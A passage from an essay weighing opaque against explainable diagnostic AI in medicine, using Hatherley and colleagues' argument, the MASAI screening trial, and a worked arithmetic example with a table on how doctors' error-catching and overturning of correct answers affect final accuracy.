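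They also point out that accuracy matters less for some jobs than for others. One pathologist, interviewed in a study they cite, was content for a program to flag suspicious areas without being very accurate, since a person would examine them anyway. In such a role, knowing why the program picked an area may matter more than a few points of accuracy. Patients may see things differently. In a citizens' jury study that Hatherley and colleagues mention, people were less inclined to favor explanations over accuracy in health care than in other fields.

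They conclude that always preferring the more accurate model could be a lethal prejudice too. They do not call for a ban on opaque programs, and expect some to bring large benefits. In 2022 they could say that even the most accurate systems lacked evidence of benefit to patients, but the MASAI trial has since weakened that point. It measured what happened when radiologists used the program in a real screening service, so its results reflect any advice they ignored. If accuracy figures fall short because they leave out the doctor, a trial that includes the doctor is at least as good a remedy as a readable model.

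Their main claim can still be true, and simple arithmetic shows when. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a hospital can choose between two programs for a yes-or-no diagnosis. The opaque one is right in 95% of cases, and doctors catch a tenth of its errors. The readable one is right in 93%, but doctors can see its reasons and catch half of its errors. If doctors never overturn a correct answer, the final results are

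opaque: 95% + (0.1 × 5%) = 95.5%

readable: 93% + (0.5 × 7%) = 96.5%

The less accurate program produces more correct diagnoses. For 10,000 patients, the difference is 100 diagnoses.

In the example, the readable program does better only if doctors catch more than about 36% of its mistakes. The experiments with doctors and members of the public give little reason to assume that doctors would catch that many.

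Doctors who look for errors will also reject some correct answers. Because correct answers are much more common than errors, rejecting even a small share of them introduces many new errors. The table uses the same invented programs and the same shares of errors caught, and varies only how often doctors overturn correct answers.

| Correct answers overturned | Final accuracy, opaque | Final accuracy, readable |
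|---|---|---|
| None with either program | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| None with the opaque program, 2% with the readable one | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| 5% with both | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| 5% with the opaque program, 2% with the readable one | 90.8% | 94.6% |

If readability encourages doctors to second-guess the program, the advantage disappears once they overturn slightly more than one correct answer in a hundred. If they are equally suspicious of both programs, the readable one stays ahead, but the hospital would do better following either program without question. In the last row, which is the case Hatherley and colleagues have in mind, doctors' distrust does more harm to the opaque program's results, and the readable program comes out well ahead despite its lower accuracy.

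A trial could determine which row a real hospital is in, which no general argument about medicine can do. It would give some doctors an opaque program and others a readable one for the same diagnosis, then count the program errors the doctors caught and the correct answers they rejected. MASAI compared AI support with no AI, so it cannot settle the choice between the two kinds of program.
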